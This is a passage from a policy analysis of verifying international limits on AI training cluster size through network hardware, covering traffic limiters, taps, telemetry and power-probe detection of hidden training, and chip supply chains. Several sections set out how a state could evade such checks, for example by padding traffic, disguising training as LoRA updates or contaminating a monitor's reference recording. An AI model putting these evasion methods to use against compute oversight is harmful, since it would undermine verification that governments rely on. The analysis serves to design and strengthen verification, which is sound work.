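The verifier's equipment also creates a risk for the state being checked, because it might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Inspecting the chips may not rule this out. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

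Lucid Computing proposes putting two traffic limiters in series, one made by each side, so that no single device has to be trusted by both. The prover's limiter is placed on the outside, where it can also protect the prover's secrets by restricting any extra data the verifier's limiter sends. However, the example data centre would need 32 limiters instead of 16, and either side's limiter could cut off the pod through failure or sabotage.

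Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, instead of one, to enforce rules on an accelerator. All three would run the same instructions, and the system would follow any two that agreed. One faulty processor could then neither approve a forbidden connection nor block a permitted one. However, they warn that using more suppliers may give an attacker more chances to plant a processor that sabotages the accelerator.

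Passive splitters also let the prover check everything that the verifier's device sends, which nacicankaya calls "tapping the taps". In Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device, the prover compares its copy of each traffic fingerprint, or hash, with one calculated from its stored data. A second device, controlled by the prover, releases the hashes on a fixed schedule so that the verifier's processor can't hide a message in their timing. Another splitter after this device lets the verifier check that the prover hasn't changed the hashes.

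For a device that receives and resends traffic, nacicankaya would put splitters on both sides so that the prover could see whether the device altered the traffic. The same arrangement could check the byte counts from a traffic limiter. It would reveal unexpected messages, but it would reveal a hidden command to shut the device down only once somebody used that command.

Both sides also have to make sure that the device they inspected is the one technicians install. nacicankaya suggests filming the devices throughout transit, because someone could otherwise swap an approved tap for a fake.

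### If a state leaves the agreement

Seals and cameras no longer restrain a state that has decided to leave the agreement, so the important measure is then how quickly it can restore a large cluster. The times below for fibres and adapters are rough estimates, based on ten technicians working eight hours a day at five minutes per fibre and 15 minutes per adapter.

| Limit | How the state could undo it | Time |
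|---|---|---|
| Two-speed devices | Turn 16 selectors to fast mode | Minutes |
| Slow transceivers | Swap the modules at 16 exits | Minutes |
| Switch settings | Load new settings | Minutes, if the operator controls them |
| Separate fibre networks | Move 1,920 fibres back | Two days |
| Adapter limits | Replace 2,048 cards | Just over six days |
| Accelerator limits | Replace the accelerators or defeat their protections | Probably months or years |

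The state could start training before finishing all this work. In four hours, one technician could replace one adapter in every pod, which would provide enough bandwidth for the Covenant-72B method. Turning the selectors to fast mode would give each pod 50 GB/s. At that speed, exchanging the gradients for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 16 seconds, while each training step originally took 6.2 seconds. Standard training would therefore run at somewhat under half its normal speed.

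Scher and Thiergart see this flexibility as both a benefit and a weakness. Governments could change the pod size, or allow large training runs again if they became safe. An easy exit might also make a government more willing to join. But a new government could abandon the limit just as easily, and Scher and Thiergart cite the United States leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They conclude that a limit meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than network equipment.

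A quick exit would still give other countries some time to react. They would know immediately if a state expelled the inspectors, and a large training run could take weeks or months. If their own clusters were also under network limits, they could restore those clusters within days.

Accelerator limits would give them more time, especially if the accelerators needed regular licences. Under the three-month renewals that Petrie and colleagues suggest, if a state left the agreement, nobody would renew its licences and its fast links could close. The power to refuse renewal could also discourage states from joining. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many governments will reject a system that lets one foreign authority disable their chips. Even a secure accelerator limit might not last indefinitely, because a state could build its own unrestricted accelerators given enough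 years, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

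## What does each placement reveal to a verifier?

A verifier needs some information from the data centre to know whether the limit still works. For a bandwidth cap, a signed yes or no each day might be enough. Most of the devices can report far more, including details that companies and armed forces keep secret.

### From a verdict to the traffic itself

The table runs roughly from the least revealing disclosure to the most revealing.

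| Disclosure | Placements that can produce it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | Any device that can measure traffic and sign a message | Whether the site complied |
| List of chip identities | Accelerators and adapters; switches, for the devices plugged into them | The site's computing power |
| Total bytes leaving a pod | Adapters, switches and boundary devices; accelerators, if they add up their counts | Model size and number of users |
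| Which machine sent data to which, and when | Switches and DPUs | The size of each job and how the developer splits the model |
| Hashes of traffic | Network taps; DPUs at lower speeds | Little at first, but the prover must later produce selected data |
| The traffic itself | Network taps | Prompts, answers and model weights |

Ordinary transceivers can't produce any of these disclosures.

A limit in the accelerator doesn't have to disclose which chips form a cluster. With local key tables, no list of a cluster's members has to leave the building. But if an outside authority approves the connections, as in one of Petrie and Aarne's versions, it receives a list of each cluster's members before work starts. A map built from switch reports is harder to keep private, because somebody has to combine the lists from all the switches.

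The verifier learns less from a hash alone than from a record of connections, but the hash commits the prover to supplying the matching data later. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the secure facility that checks this data doesn't show it to the verifier. The verifier can also use a hash to confirm a guess about the data. If the prover loads a public model without encryption, the verifier could hash the same file in the same way and look for a match.

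### Estimating a model's size from its traffic

Even a byte count can reveal a model's parameter count, which may be secret. Suppose several pods each train a copy of a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) and exchange full gradients at two bytes per parameter. If a pod's counter rises by 810 GB at each exchange, the model has about 810 ÷ 2 = 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do the same calculation in reverse for DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion parameters would produce a 1.342 TB gradient. DeepSeek-R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the gradient's size wouldn't reveal how many.

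The estimate is only as good as the verifier's assumptions about the training method. If the verifier assumes one full gradient at two bytes per parameter, the same 405-billion-parameter model could give very different results:

| What the prover does | Sent per exchange | Verifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the full gradient once, at two bytes per parameter | 810 GB | 405 billion |
| Uses one byte per parameter | 405 GB | 203 billion |
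| Combines gradients in a ring of 16 pods | 1,519 GB | 759 billion |
| Splits each copy of the model evenly over four pods | 203 GB, plus activations | At least 101 billion |
| Compresses updates as in Covenant-72B | 11 GB | 5.5 billion |

A verifier who knew the method could correct for it, and engineers use only a few common ones.

Under a strict cap, compliant pods wouldn't exchange full gradients. They would still load models, and at two bytes per parameter, loading Llama also takes 810 GB. Serving traffic also has commercial value, because a competitor could use the number of tokens a pod writes to estimate the developer's sales. A pod that sends bare tokens of 17 bits each and averages 1.6 Mb/s over a day has written about 8 billion tokens.

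Coarser reports weaken these inferences. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's five-minute averages, the separate bursts of training appeared as a flat line. In five minutes, a pod training Llama at Meta's original pace would send about 39 TB, which could be 48 exchanges for a 405-billion-parameter model or 24 for one twice as large. To tell them apart, the verifier would need to know how long a training step takes, which a power measurement might show.

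Rounding also helps, but less when the reported total covers many loads. If the counter rounds up to the next terabyte, one 810 GB load appears as 1 TB, which is consistent with any model of up to 500 billion parameters. Ten loads total 8.1 TB and appear as 9 TB. A verifier who knows there were ten loads can narrow the model's size to between 400 and 450 billion parameters.

The prover could also hide its real traffic volume with padding. *RFC 9347* (Hopps), a proposed internet standard, describes an encrypted tunnel that sends packets of a fixed size at a constant rate. Under a cap of 5 Mb/s, a pod could send 54 GB every day whether it was busy or idle. Padding uses little bandwidth at such a low rate, but it would also hide a small compressed update from a verifier who relied on alarms. A hard cap would still limit how fast the update could leave.

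### Who sent data to whom

Switches can record the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer without keeping its contents. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used such records to find faults on a cloud platform whose customers don't disclose how they train their models.

Their software first groups accelerators that exchange data, since accelerators working on different jobs don't communicate. Switches can't record traffic that stays inside a server, so the software then merges groups that use exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs among 2,880 accelerators, and the platform's engineers confirmed the result with the users.

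The software then works out how each job divides the model. Accelerators that hold successive layers send each other transfers of a constant size. Gradient synchronisation produces larger exchanges at the end of each step, split into transfers of several sizes. In five jobs with 1,024 accelerators each, the software needed only one minute of records to classify every communicating pair correctly. In another test on 1,024 accelerators, its reconstructed timeline of the training steps was within 0.3 per cent of the training software's own logs.

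The first step alone would show a verifier whether a job used more accelerators than the limit allows. The later steps expose more than the verifier needs, and Jiang and colleagues note that customers want to keep their machine counts and training layouts private. None of these tests included a prover trying to hide a job. Such a prover could relay data through storage servers to make one job look like several, or add dummy transfers to disguise its layout.

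### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the contents of a packet, but not its size, direction or timing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested how much an eavesdropper could infer from these details. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges between users and ten language models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy (guessing would give 10 per cent) and the category of the prompt, such as mathematics or coding, with 76.7 per cent accuracy (guessing would give 17 per cent). In a separate test with teams of AI agents, it identified which of ten types of task they were doing with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

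The classifier had seen examples of every model and category it had to recognise. A verifier wouldn't have examples of a secret model, so it would do worse. The results apply most directly to prompts and answers crossing a pod's boundary, because the study didn't cover traffic among accelerators. The results are a reason to give the verifier hourly totals instead of packet records, since the totals leave out the timing that the classifier relied on. Scale-up links can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) describes attacks that exploit such leaks in Nvidia's connections between accelerators.

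Encryption doesn't prevent later checks. Cankaya and colleagues propose either placing their tap where the data centre has already decrypted the traffic, or hashing the encrypted data and having the prover store the keys. In the second case, the secure facility could decrypt the selected samples once the keys were no longer in use.

### Telling training from serving

A verifier can measure the accelerator itself to learn what it is doing, even when no unusual traffic leaves the pod. Scher and Thiergart worried that a prover could defeat many such checks by running training perhaps 20 per cent slower to make it look like serving. Three studies from 2026 suggest that disguising training is harder than that, at least on the hardware they tested.

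Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia accelerators already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They took each reading once a second over 1,404 runs on nine accelerator models, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They also tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it on the others. It detected most families reliably, but only 43 per cent of cases in the hardest, which mixed short LoRA updates with ordinary serving. The readings don't include weights or training data, but memory use gives a rough upper limit on a model's size and utilisation shows when the site is busy.

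These readings come from software that the prover controls, so a treaty would need hardware that stops the prover from faking them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200 accelerator. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but caught the fourth, again based on LoRA, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

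A power probe could also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Their own classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 samples, so an agreement could require a much slower probe, which would probably leak less.

Both studies trained their classifiers on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of an H200 doing permitted work and used a monitor that raised an alarm when the current looked different from that recording. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 2,048 accelerators would produce about 230 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to look for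 simultaneous alarms from many accelerators.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recording, about 28 minutes of permitted work that it uses to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that recording, the monitor missed all the training in one test where training ran alongside serving. It still detected undisguised training, so a simple check with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem.

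Detecting training doesn't by itself show a violation, because a cluster-size limit normally allows training within a pod. These methods would be more useful if the rule reserved some pods for serving, as Lucid Computing's design does. The two current-probe studies each used a single accelerator, so they show little about how well the method would work across a data centre.

### Computing the verdict on site

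A device can keep its measurements private by comparing them with the rule itself. For a bandwidth cap, a boundary device might work like this:

1. It counts the bytes leaving the pod in each minute and keeps the counts in protected memory.
2. At a fixed time each day, it checks whether any minute exceeded the cap.
3. It signs a short message with the date, its own identity and the word "below" or "above".
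4. The prover checks that the message contains nothing else, and the verifier checks the signature.

The verifier should need the prover's approval to change the threshold in its question. If it could ask whether yesterday's total was above 1,024 GB, then pick a new threshold after each answer, 11 answers would locate any total up to 2,048 GB to within 1 GB. That is precise enough to estimate a model's size to within half a billion parameters.

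Rules about the type of work need more complex checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a secure processor could examine power use, memory use and communication patterns, or that a language model running on site could review the logs. Such checks will sometimes flag permitted work. If the prover doesn't want to reveal that work to clear itself, it could instead produce a harmless job that triggers the same false alarm.

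The device could also store its logs locally and release them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or after a delay long enough for the secrets to lose their value. A better classifier could then recheck the old logs, so a prover who cheated successfully today would still risk discovery. But spies could steal stored logs, a risk that a device would avoid if it erased its counts each day.

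### Military and intelligence sites

A company may agree to disclose some information about how many chips it has, but an intelligence agency may treat even the times when its accelerators are busy as secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that military data centres could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance.

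Those statements can reveal a site's size and working hours. If 16 boundary devices each send a verdict and the agreed pod size is 128, the verifier can infer that the site has up to 2,048 accelerators. If a device reports only when its pod is active, it also discloses when the site is working, so every device should report on a fixed schedule, even when its pod is idle. To hide the site's size, the state could install more boundary devices than it needs, so that their number gave only an upper limit on the number of pods. Alternatively, a computer on site could combine all the verdicts into one, but both sides would have to trust that computer, and the verifier would still need evidence that the combined verdict covered every pod.

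Inspections may reveal more than the reports do. Inspectors tracing cables and counting ports would also see the racks, power supply and cooling, which is a serious disadvantage of network limits at secret sites. Limits built into the accelerators would require less access, although someone would still have to confirm that the site had no unrestricted accelerators.

Exempting military sites would protect their secrets but leave an obvious place to train a forbidden model. *International Security Applications* (Aarne and Petrie) says states might in many cases trust their intelligence agencies to find the important undeclared sites.

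### Complex chips or simple devices

A check that runs inside the accelerator can use the most information. Baker and colleagues think features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error in checking a prover's claims. But one side may not trust the supplier of those chips, while both sides could vet a separate device.

Publishing a chip's design may not be enough to rule out a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards whose designs were open to inspection. They suggest that rivals design the security hardware together and justify each choice, which would make it harder to hide a flaw.

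Nuclear arms control is a discouraging precedent. Inspectors want to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works, so researchers have built devices that measure its radiation and show only pass or fail. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system, because it was too hard to show that the electronics contained no hidden switches or leaks.

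They responded by building a prototype around a much simpler computer, an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Engineers have mapped its whole circuit, and its makers could hardly have planted a flaw for a use nobody had yet imagined. The prototype detected small differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. It still needed a secret reference measurement from a real warhead, much as Kimpson's monitor needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work.

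A bandwidth cap is simple enough for a similar approach. At Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s, a pod sends about 83 full-size packets a second, so a processor running at one million cycles a second would have about 12,000 cycles to count each one. A 400 Gb/s link carries about 33 million packets a second, far too many for that processor to count. Even at 1 Mb/s, a more modern chip would have to receive the Ethernet signal, and both sides would have to inspect that chip too.

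For a cap on traffic at the edge of a pod, the simple device is the better choice, because checking compliance requires only counting bytes and comparing the count with the cap. Rules about the work inside the pod would need measurements from the accelerators or their power supply, and the two sides would have to agree on much more complicated equipment.

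## Who makes the equipment, and does that help enforcement?

Nvidia and Broadcom, both American companies, design most of the chips in the switches that connect accelerators, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all chips that advanced. If a treaty required new switches to sign port reports or new adapters to accept group keys, a handful of companies could add those features to most new equipment. A prover could still connect pods with other equipment, because low-communication training can run over switches made for offices.

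### Suppliers at each layer

Nvidia dominates the accelerator market. Its data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Sean (2026) estimates in *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*, a guide for investors, that about $17.5 billion of that came from networking. This leaves roughly $71.5 billion, mostly from accelerators and the systems built around them. Broadcom, which develops custom accelerators with cloud companies such as Google, earned about $12.2 billion from them in nearly the same quarter. The remaining makers would together have to sell about another $59 billion to push Nvidia below half the market. Revenue understates the cloud companies' share of the chips, however, because they don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on their own designs.

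Switch sales are better documented. Nvidia had 21.5 per cent of data-centre Ethernet switch revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and Arista had 20.7 per cent, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). The same figures imply that Cisco had about 18 per cent, so these three American companies took about 60 per cent of a $10.0 billion market. Shares can change quickly. Nvidia's was 25.9 per cent three quarters earlier (IDC, 2025).

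The order is different inside AI clusters. Celestica sold the most Ethernet switches for AI networks in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco, according to figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro in Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Celestica is a Canadian manufacturer that builds many of the switches cloud companies design for themselves. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Celestica together made nearly half of these sales in 2025. Ethernet made up just over two-thirds of all switch sales in AI clusters, and most of the rest was InfiniBand, which Nvidia sells almost alone. The two companies therefore probably had a little under two-thirds of the total.

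| Layer | Leading makers | Firms needed to cover most of the supply | Their governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom (US); Huawei (China) | 1 | US |
| Network adapters | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, and Amazon for its own servers (US) | 2 to 4 | US |
| Switch chips | Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell, Cisco (US) | 2 | US |
| Complete switches for AI clusters | Celestica (Canada); Nvidia, Arista, Cisco (US) | 2 | US and Canada |
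| Optical transceivers | InnoLight, Eoptolink (China); Coherent (US) | About 3 | China and US |
| Signal processors in transceivers | Broadcom, Marvell (US) | 2 | US |
| Lasers in transceivers | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom (US); Mitsubishi Electric, Sumitomo Electric (Japan) | 3 to 5 | US and Japan |

The counts for accelerators and complete switches are based on sales figures. Those for adapters and optical parts are rough guesses from who the leading makers are.

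If the companies that make most of the equipment added a new feature, it would become common, but that would not be enough to enforce a limit. In the example data centre, each of the 16 pods needs about 480 Mb/s to train with the others by the Covenant-72B method. An office switch with sixteen 1 Gb/s ports and one 10 Gb/s port could carry all of that traffic to a server that averages the updates. Many companies make such switches, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Suppliers can help build a limit into the equipment that a data centre declares, but inspectors would still have to look for undeclared equipment.

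### Design and manufacture

Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell design their leading chips but rely on TSMC to make them. Accelerators have other supply bottlenecks too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator to its memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or to halt production if tracking fails. This effort would involve Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, though inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants alone could count most new accelerators.

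Network chips are harder to control this way, even though many come from the same factories. Most switch chips don't use high-bandwidth memory, which removes one of the bottlenecks. Older switch chips also remain good enough. The 64-port switches in the example data centre need a chip that can handle 64 × 400 Gb/s = 25.6 Tb/s, and Broadcom announced one in 2019. A prover could build the whole network from equipment sold years before any agreement. An accelerator from 2019 would be far less useful for training a frontier model today.

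A count of network chips at the factory would also not show where the chips go. TSMC knows how many switch chips it has made for Broadcom, Broadcom knows which switch makers bought them, and the switch makers know which customers received the finished switches. A verifier would have to combine records from all three. Even then, customers can resell switches or move them to another building.

Assembly adds more countries to the supply chain. Celestica makes equipment in Thailand and Malaysia, and both InnoLight and Eoptolink have factories in Thailand as well as China. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule restricts certain sales by foreign companies if their products rely on American technology. The US can use the rule to block a shipment from some foreign factories, but an inspector still needs the local government's permission to visit them.

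### Nvidia on both sides of a link

Nvidia sells the accelerator, the NVLink switches inside the rack, the network adapter, the DPU that configures it, and the Ethernet or InfiniBand switch at the other end of the cable. Its networking revenue tripled in a year to $14.8 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026. IDC counted only $2.1 billion of Nvidia's Ethernet switch sales in an overlapping quarter, so most of the revenue came from other networking products. Nvidia's 21.5 per cent share of the Ethernet market therefore greatly understates its role in the networks around its own accelerators. *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the company as trying to lock down the network layer of the largest AI data centres.

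Nvidia makes both accelerators and network equipment, which is convenient for a regulator that trusts it. The company could make accelerators that work only with their assigned adapters, which would close the loophole of swapping cards. It could also give every device compatible keys and report formats. IDC analyst Paul Nicholson says Nvidia's combined design of accelerators and networks wins orders that makers of stand-alone switches can't match, so customers are already buying the two together.

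A verifier might check the devices against one another by comparing the accelerator's list of partners, the adapter's count of bytes and the switch's list of ports. If Nvidia made all three devices, it also supplied their keys and signed their firmware. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing keys might be able to falsify all three reports, and so could Nvidia itself, under a secret order from the US government. Agreement among the reports would then be little better evidence than a single report.

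China would have reason to object. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any in its chips and publicly opposed building kill switches into them. A cluster-size limit doesn't need a kill switch, but a licence that lets someone abroad shut off an accelerator's fast links would look similar to many customers.

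A verifier could gain some independence by requiring switches from another company. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks can use either InfiniBand or Ethernet to connect to other racks, and Broadcom's chips go into Ethernet switches from many makers. A Broadcom-based switch could report an Nvidia adapter that the owner had left out of its declaration. This approach wouldn't work for NVLink inside the rack, where Nvidia makes both the accelerators and the switches.

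Broadcom isn't fully independent either. It helps develop custom accelerators and sells switch chips, adapters and the signal processors in transceivers, so in some cloud companies' clusters it helps make the equipment at both ends of the link. An American regulator checking an American cloud company might accept Nvidia and Broadcom as checks on each other, but a Chinese verifier probably wouldn't, because both companies answer to the same government. The Chinese verifier would want its own device on the cable, such as a splitter and a simple byte counter.

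### Open standards and cloud companies' own designs

Two industry standards could make it easier to mix suppliers. Ultra Ethernet adapts Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, mainly in the scale-out network. The group behind it released version 1.0 in June 2025 to let adapters, switches, optics and cables from different companies work together. UALink is an open alternative to NVLink for the scale-up network. Its first version, also from 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group, eight times the pod size in Scher and Thiergart's proposal.

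NVLink is still common in scale-up networks, but Ethernet has started to compete with it. In January 2026, Dell'Oro Group forecast strong adoption of UALink and expected Ethernet to win in the long term in both scale-up and scale-out networks. *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (Dell'Oro Group, 2026) reports that scale-up Ethernet had entered volume production by the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra is a switch chip for scale-up Ethernet.

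A verifier might then be able to put a limit inside a rack without relying on the accelerator's maker. A switch from a second company could enforce the size limit on the scale-up group, and a third company could supply a replacement if either side lost confidence in that switch. A standard could also define one format for signed port reports, so that a verifier wouldn't need different software for each brand.

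Open standards also make suppliers harder to control, because if any company can build a compatible switch, a treaty has to persuade more firms and a prover has more places to buy a switch without the limit. For now, the standards are not fully open in practice. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026) warns that open Ethernet doesn't make every AI network interchangeable, and advises buyers to ask which parts tie them to one vendor. A certified switch from a second supplier might therefore work, but more slowly or with fewer features.

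Because Celestica leads in AI switches, many of them follow designs from the cloud companies that a verifier would be checking. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. A cloud company could write its switches' operating system, choose where their keys are stored and control their updates, which is the same problem that Amazon's network cards raise.

The switch chip is a better place for an outside check, because the cloud company usually buys it. Broadcom says its Tomahawk 6 is in use both at large cloud companies that develop accelerators with Broadcom and at others that don't. If Broadcom built a secret key and a port counter into the chip, switches from Celestica, Arista and others could all produce the same report. The cloud company's software would pass the report on but couldn't forge the signature. No such feature is on sale for this purpose, and Broadcom's customers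 would have little commercial reason to ask for it.

### Chinese transceivers and switch chips

China's position is strongest in transceivers. The Chinese companies InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the world's largest makers, and they sell many of their modules to American cloud companies, whose data centres depend on them. But the most valuable parts inside often come from other countries. The American companies Broadcom and Marvell supply most of the signal processors, which are made in Taiwan, and American and Japanese companies make many of the fastest lasers.

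Huawei is the largest Chinese switch maker in IDC's rankings, with 10.6 per cent of worldwide Ethernet switch revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in the next quarter (IDC, 2026). Both figures include switches for offices, so they are a poor guide to its share in AI clusters. Huawei also designs accelerators and the links between them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 of its accelerators in one scale-up network over optical fibre. An American verifier would have the same trouble trusting three matching reports from Huawei devices as a Chinese verifier would have trusting three from Nvidia devices.

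China also has companies that specialise in switch chips. Centec, based in Suzhou, has developed one that handles 25.6 Tb/s. This is a quarter of Tomahawk 6's capacity, but it is what the example data centre's switches need, and three tiers of such switches could connect 65,536 accelerators. A Chinese cluster built this way would need more switches and more power than one using Broadcom's newest chips, but it would still be far larger than any proposed pod.

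All this arguably weakens American control. The United States couldn't impose a cluster-size limit on China by refusing to sell it switches, because China can make adequate ones. If the United States tried, China could restrict transceiver exports in return and delay American data centres. The United States has much more leverage over accelerators, where China has found it harder to replace Nvidia and TSMC.

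Alternatively, the two countries' dependence on each other for parts could give both a stake in a joint regime. This argument is weak for transceivers, which can't distinguish traffic within a pod from traffic between pods. The dependence may discourage a trade war, but it doesn't give either country a way to verify the other's compliance. It may also shrink. Techstrong IT's *Trump administration weighs ban on Chinese data center equipment* describes a proposed ban aimed at the networking layer, prompted by fears of data theft and disruption. Co-packaged optics would also move some of the module makers' work into packages sold by Nvidia and Broadcom.

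China's ability to make its own switches defeats a limit imposed by export controls, but it would make a limit that both governments had accepted easier to verify. Lucid Computing's plan for two limiters in series works only if each side can build one without the other's help. Both can, because a device that caps traffic at 5 Mb/s, or even 1 Gb/s, doesn't need an advanced chip, and each country has several companies that could make it.

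### What US export rules cover

In late 2026, US export rules cover AI networking equipment mostly when it is part of a controlled computer. The newest rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence when a data centre uses "advanced computing items" to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extends licensing to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying American-owned buyers. Guidance from May had already confirmed that suppliers need a licence to send these items to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

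Advanced computing items are mainly powerful chips and the computers that contain them. In 2023, the Department of Commerce stopped using the speed of links between chips as a test, and the thresholds have since been based on computing performance. A stand-alone switch moves data without doing much computation, so it would normally fall below them. A rack of controlled accelerators needs a licence as a whole, including the adapters and NVLink switches inside.

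Some other rules do cover separate network equipment. A long-standing entry in the US control list, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers over external links faster than 2 GB/s. It exempts passive equipment and network access controllers, and it doesn't cover ordinary Ethernet switches because they aren't specially designed for that purpose. Suppliers also need a licence to send almost any American product, including switches, to companies on the Entity List, a blacklist that has included Huawei since 2019.

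The Trump administration considered going further in early 2026. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reports that the planned rules covered networking hardware as well as accelerators. Countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. This appears to be the draft that, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department withdrew before issuing. Fudan says licensing would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted to buy.

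Even that draft wouldn't have limited cluster size, because export rules mostly decide who may buy equipment, and an approved buyer can then connect as many accelerators as it owns. But a licence could carry conditions. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it has approved security features, and lists an adjustable cluster-size limit among the options. The department could apply the same idea to networks by licensing a shipment of ordinary accelerators only if the buyer installed approved boundary devices and allowed inspections.

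### The cost to ordinary data centres

A restriction on all fast switches would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI training. Customers spent $15.4 billion on Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, and IDC attributes $5.4 billion of that to offices, campuses and other sites outside data centres. Inside data centres, switch sales for networks that connect accelerators overtook sales for ordinary front-end networks only in the second quarter, according to Dell'Oro.

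A speed threshold would narrow the rule. Switches running at 800 Gb/s accounted for 35.8 per cent of data-centre switch revenue in the first quarter, or about 23 per cent of all Ethernet switch revenue. They made up the vast majority of Ethernet switch sales for AI clusters, so a threshold of 800 Gb/s would have covered most new AI networks and exempted most other buyers, but it would have missed the example data centre, whose switches run at 400 Gb/s. A threshold of 200 Gb/s would have covered about 70 per cent of data-centre switch revenue, including much ordinary cloud equipment.

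The threshold would also become outdated. Dell'Oro expects most ports in AI networks to run at 1,600 Gb/s by 2027 and 3,200 Gb/s by 2030. Ordinary data centres tend to adopt these speeds a few years later, when prices fall. The government would have to keep raising the threshold to avoid restricting them, and each time it did, equipment fast enough for a very large cluster would become unrestricted.

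A rule that applied to sites would burden fewer people, because only sites with more accelerators than an agreed number would need pods and boundary devices. A bank or hospital with ordinary servers could still buy any switch. Covering the world's frontier AI chips would take roughly 158,000 boundary devices. That would be a modest order for an industry that has shipped more than a million 1.6 Tb/s ports alone, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026).

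Boundary devices would also strain supply less than replacing existing switches would. Dell'Oro's Sameh Boujelbene expects shortages to hold back the market for AI network switches for at least one to two years from mid-2026. If a treaty required certified replacements, data centres would have to compete for scarce new switches. A slow boundary device could use older chips that aren't in short supply.

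A cap would still affect some users who don't train AI models. Cloud companies often run ordinary servers in the same buildings as accelerators and connect both to the same storage. Customers using the ordinary servers could face inspections or slower connections unless the company gave the accelerators a separate hall and network. Scientists who run weather or physics simulations on thousands of accelerators at once would be affected most. Their simulations need fast links across the whole cluster, as training does, so a cap would stop their work too. They would need an exemption, and the verifier would then have to check by other means that nobody was training a model on the exempt machines.

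CNAS warns that blanket controls on American chips encourage foreign firms to remove American companies from their supply chains. American switches would be easier to replace than American accelerators, since other countries already make usable switches. If only American suppliers had to include the limit, buyers who wanted to avoid it could buy from foreign suppliers.
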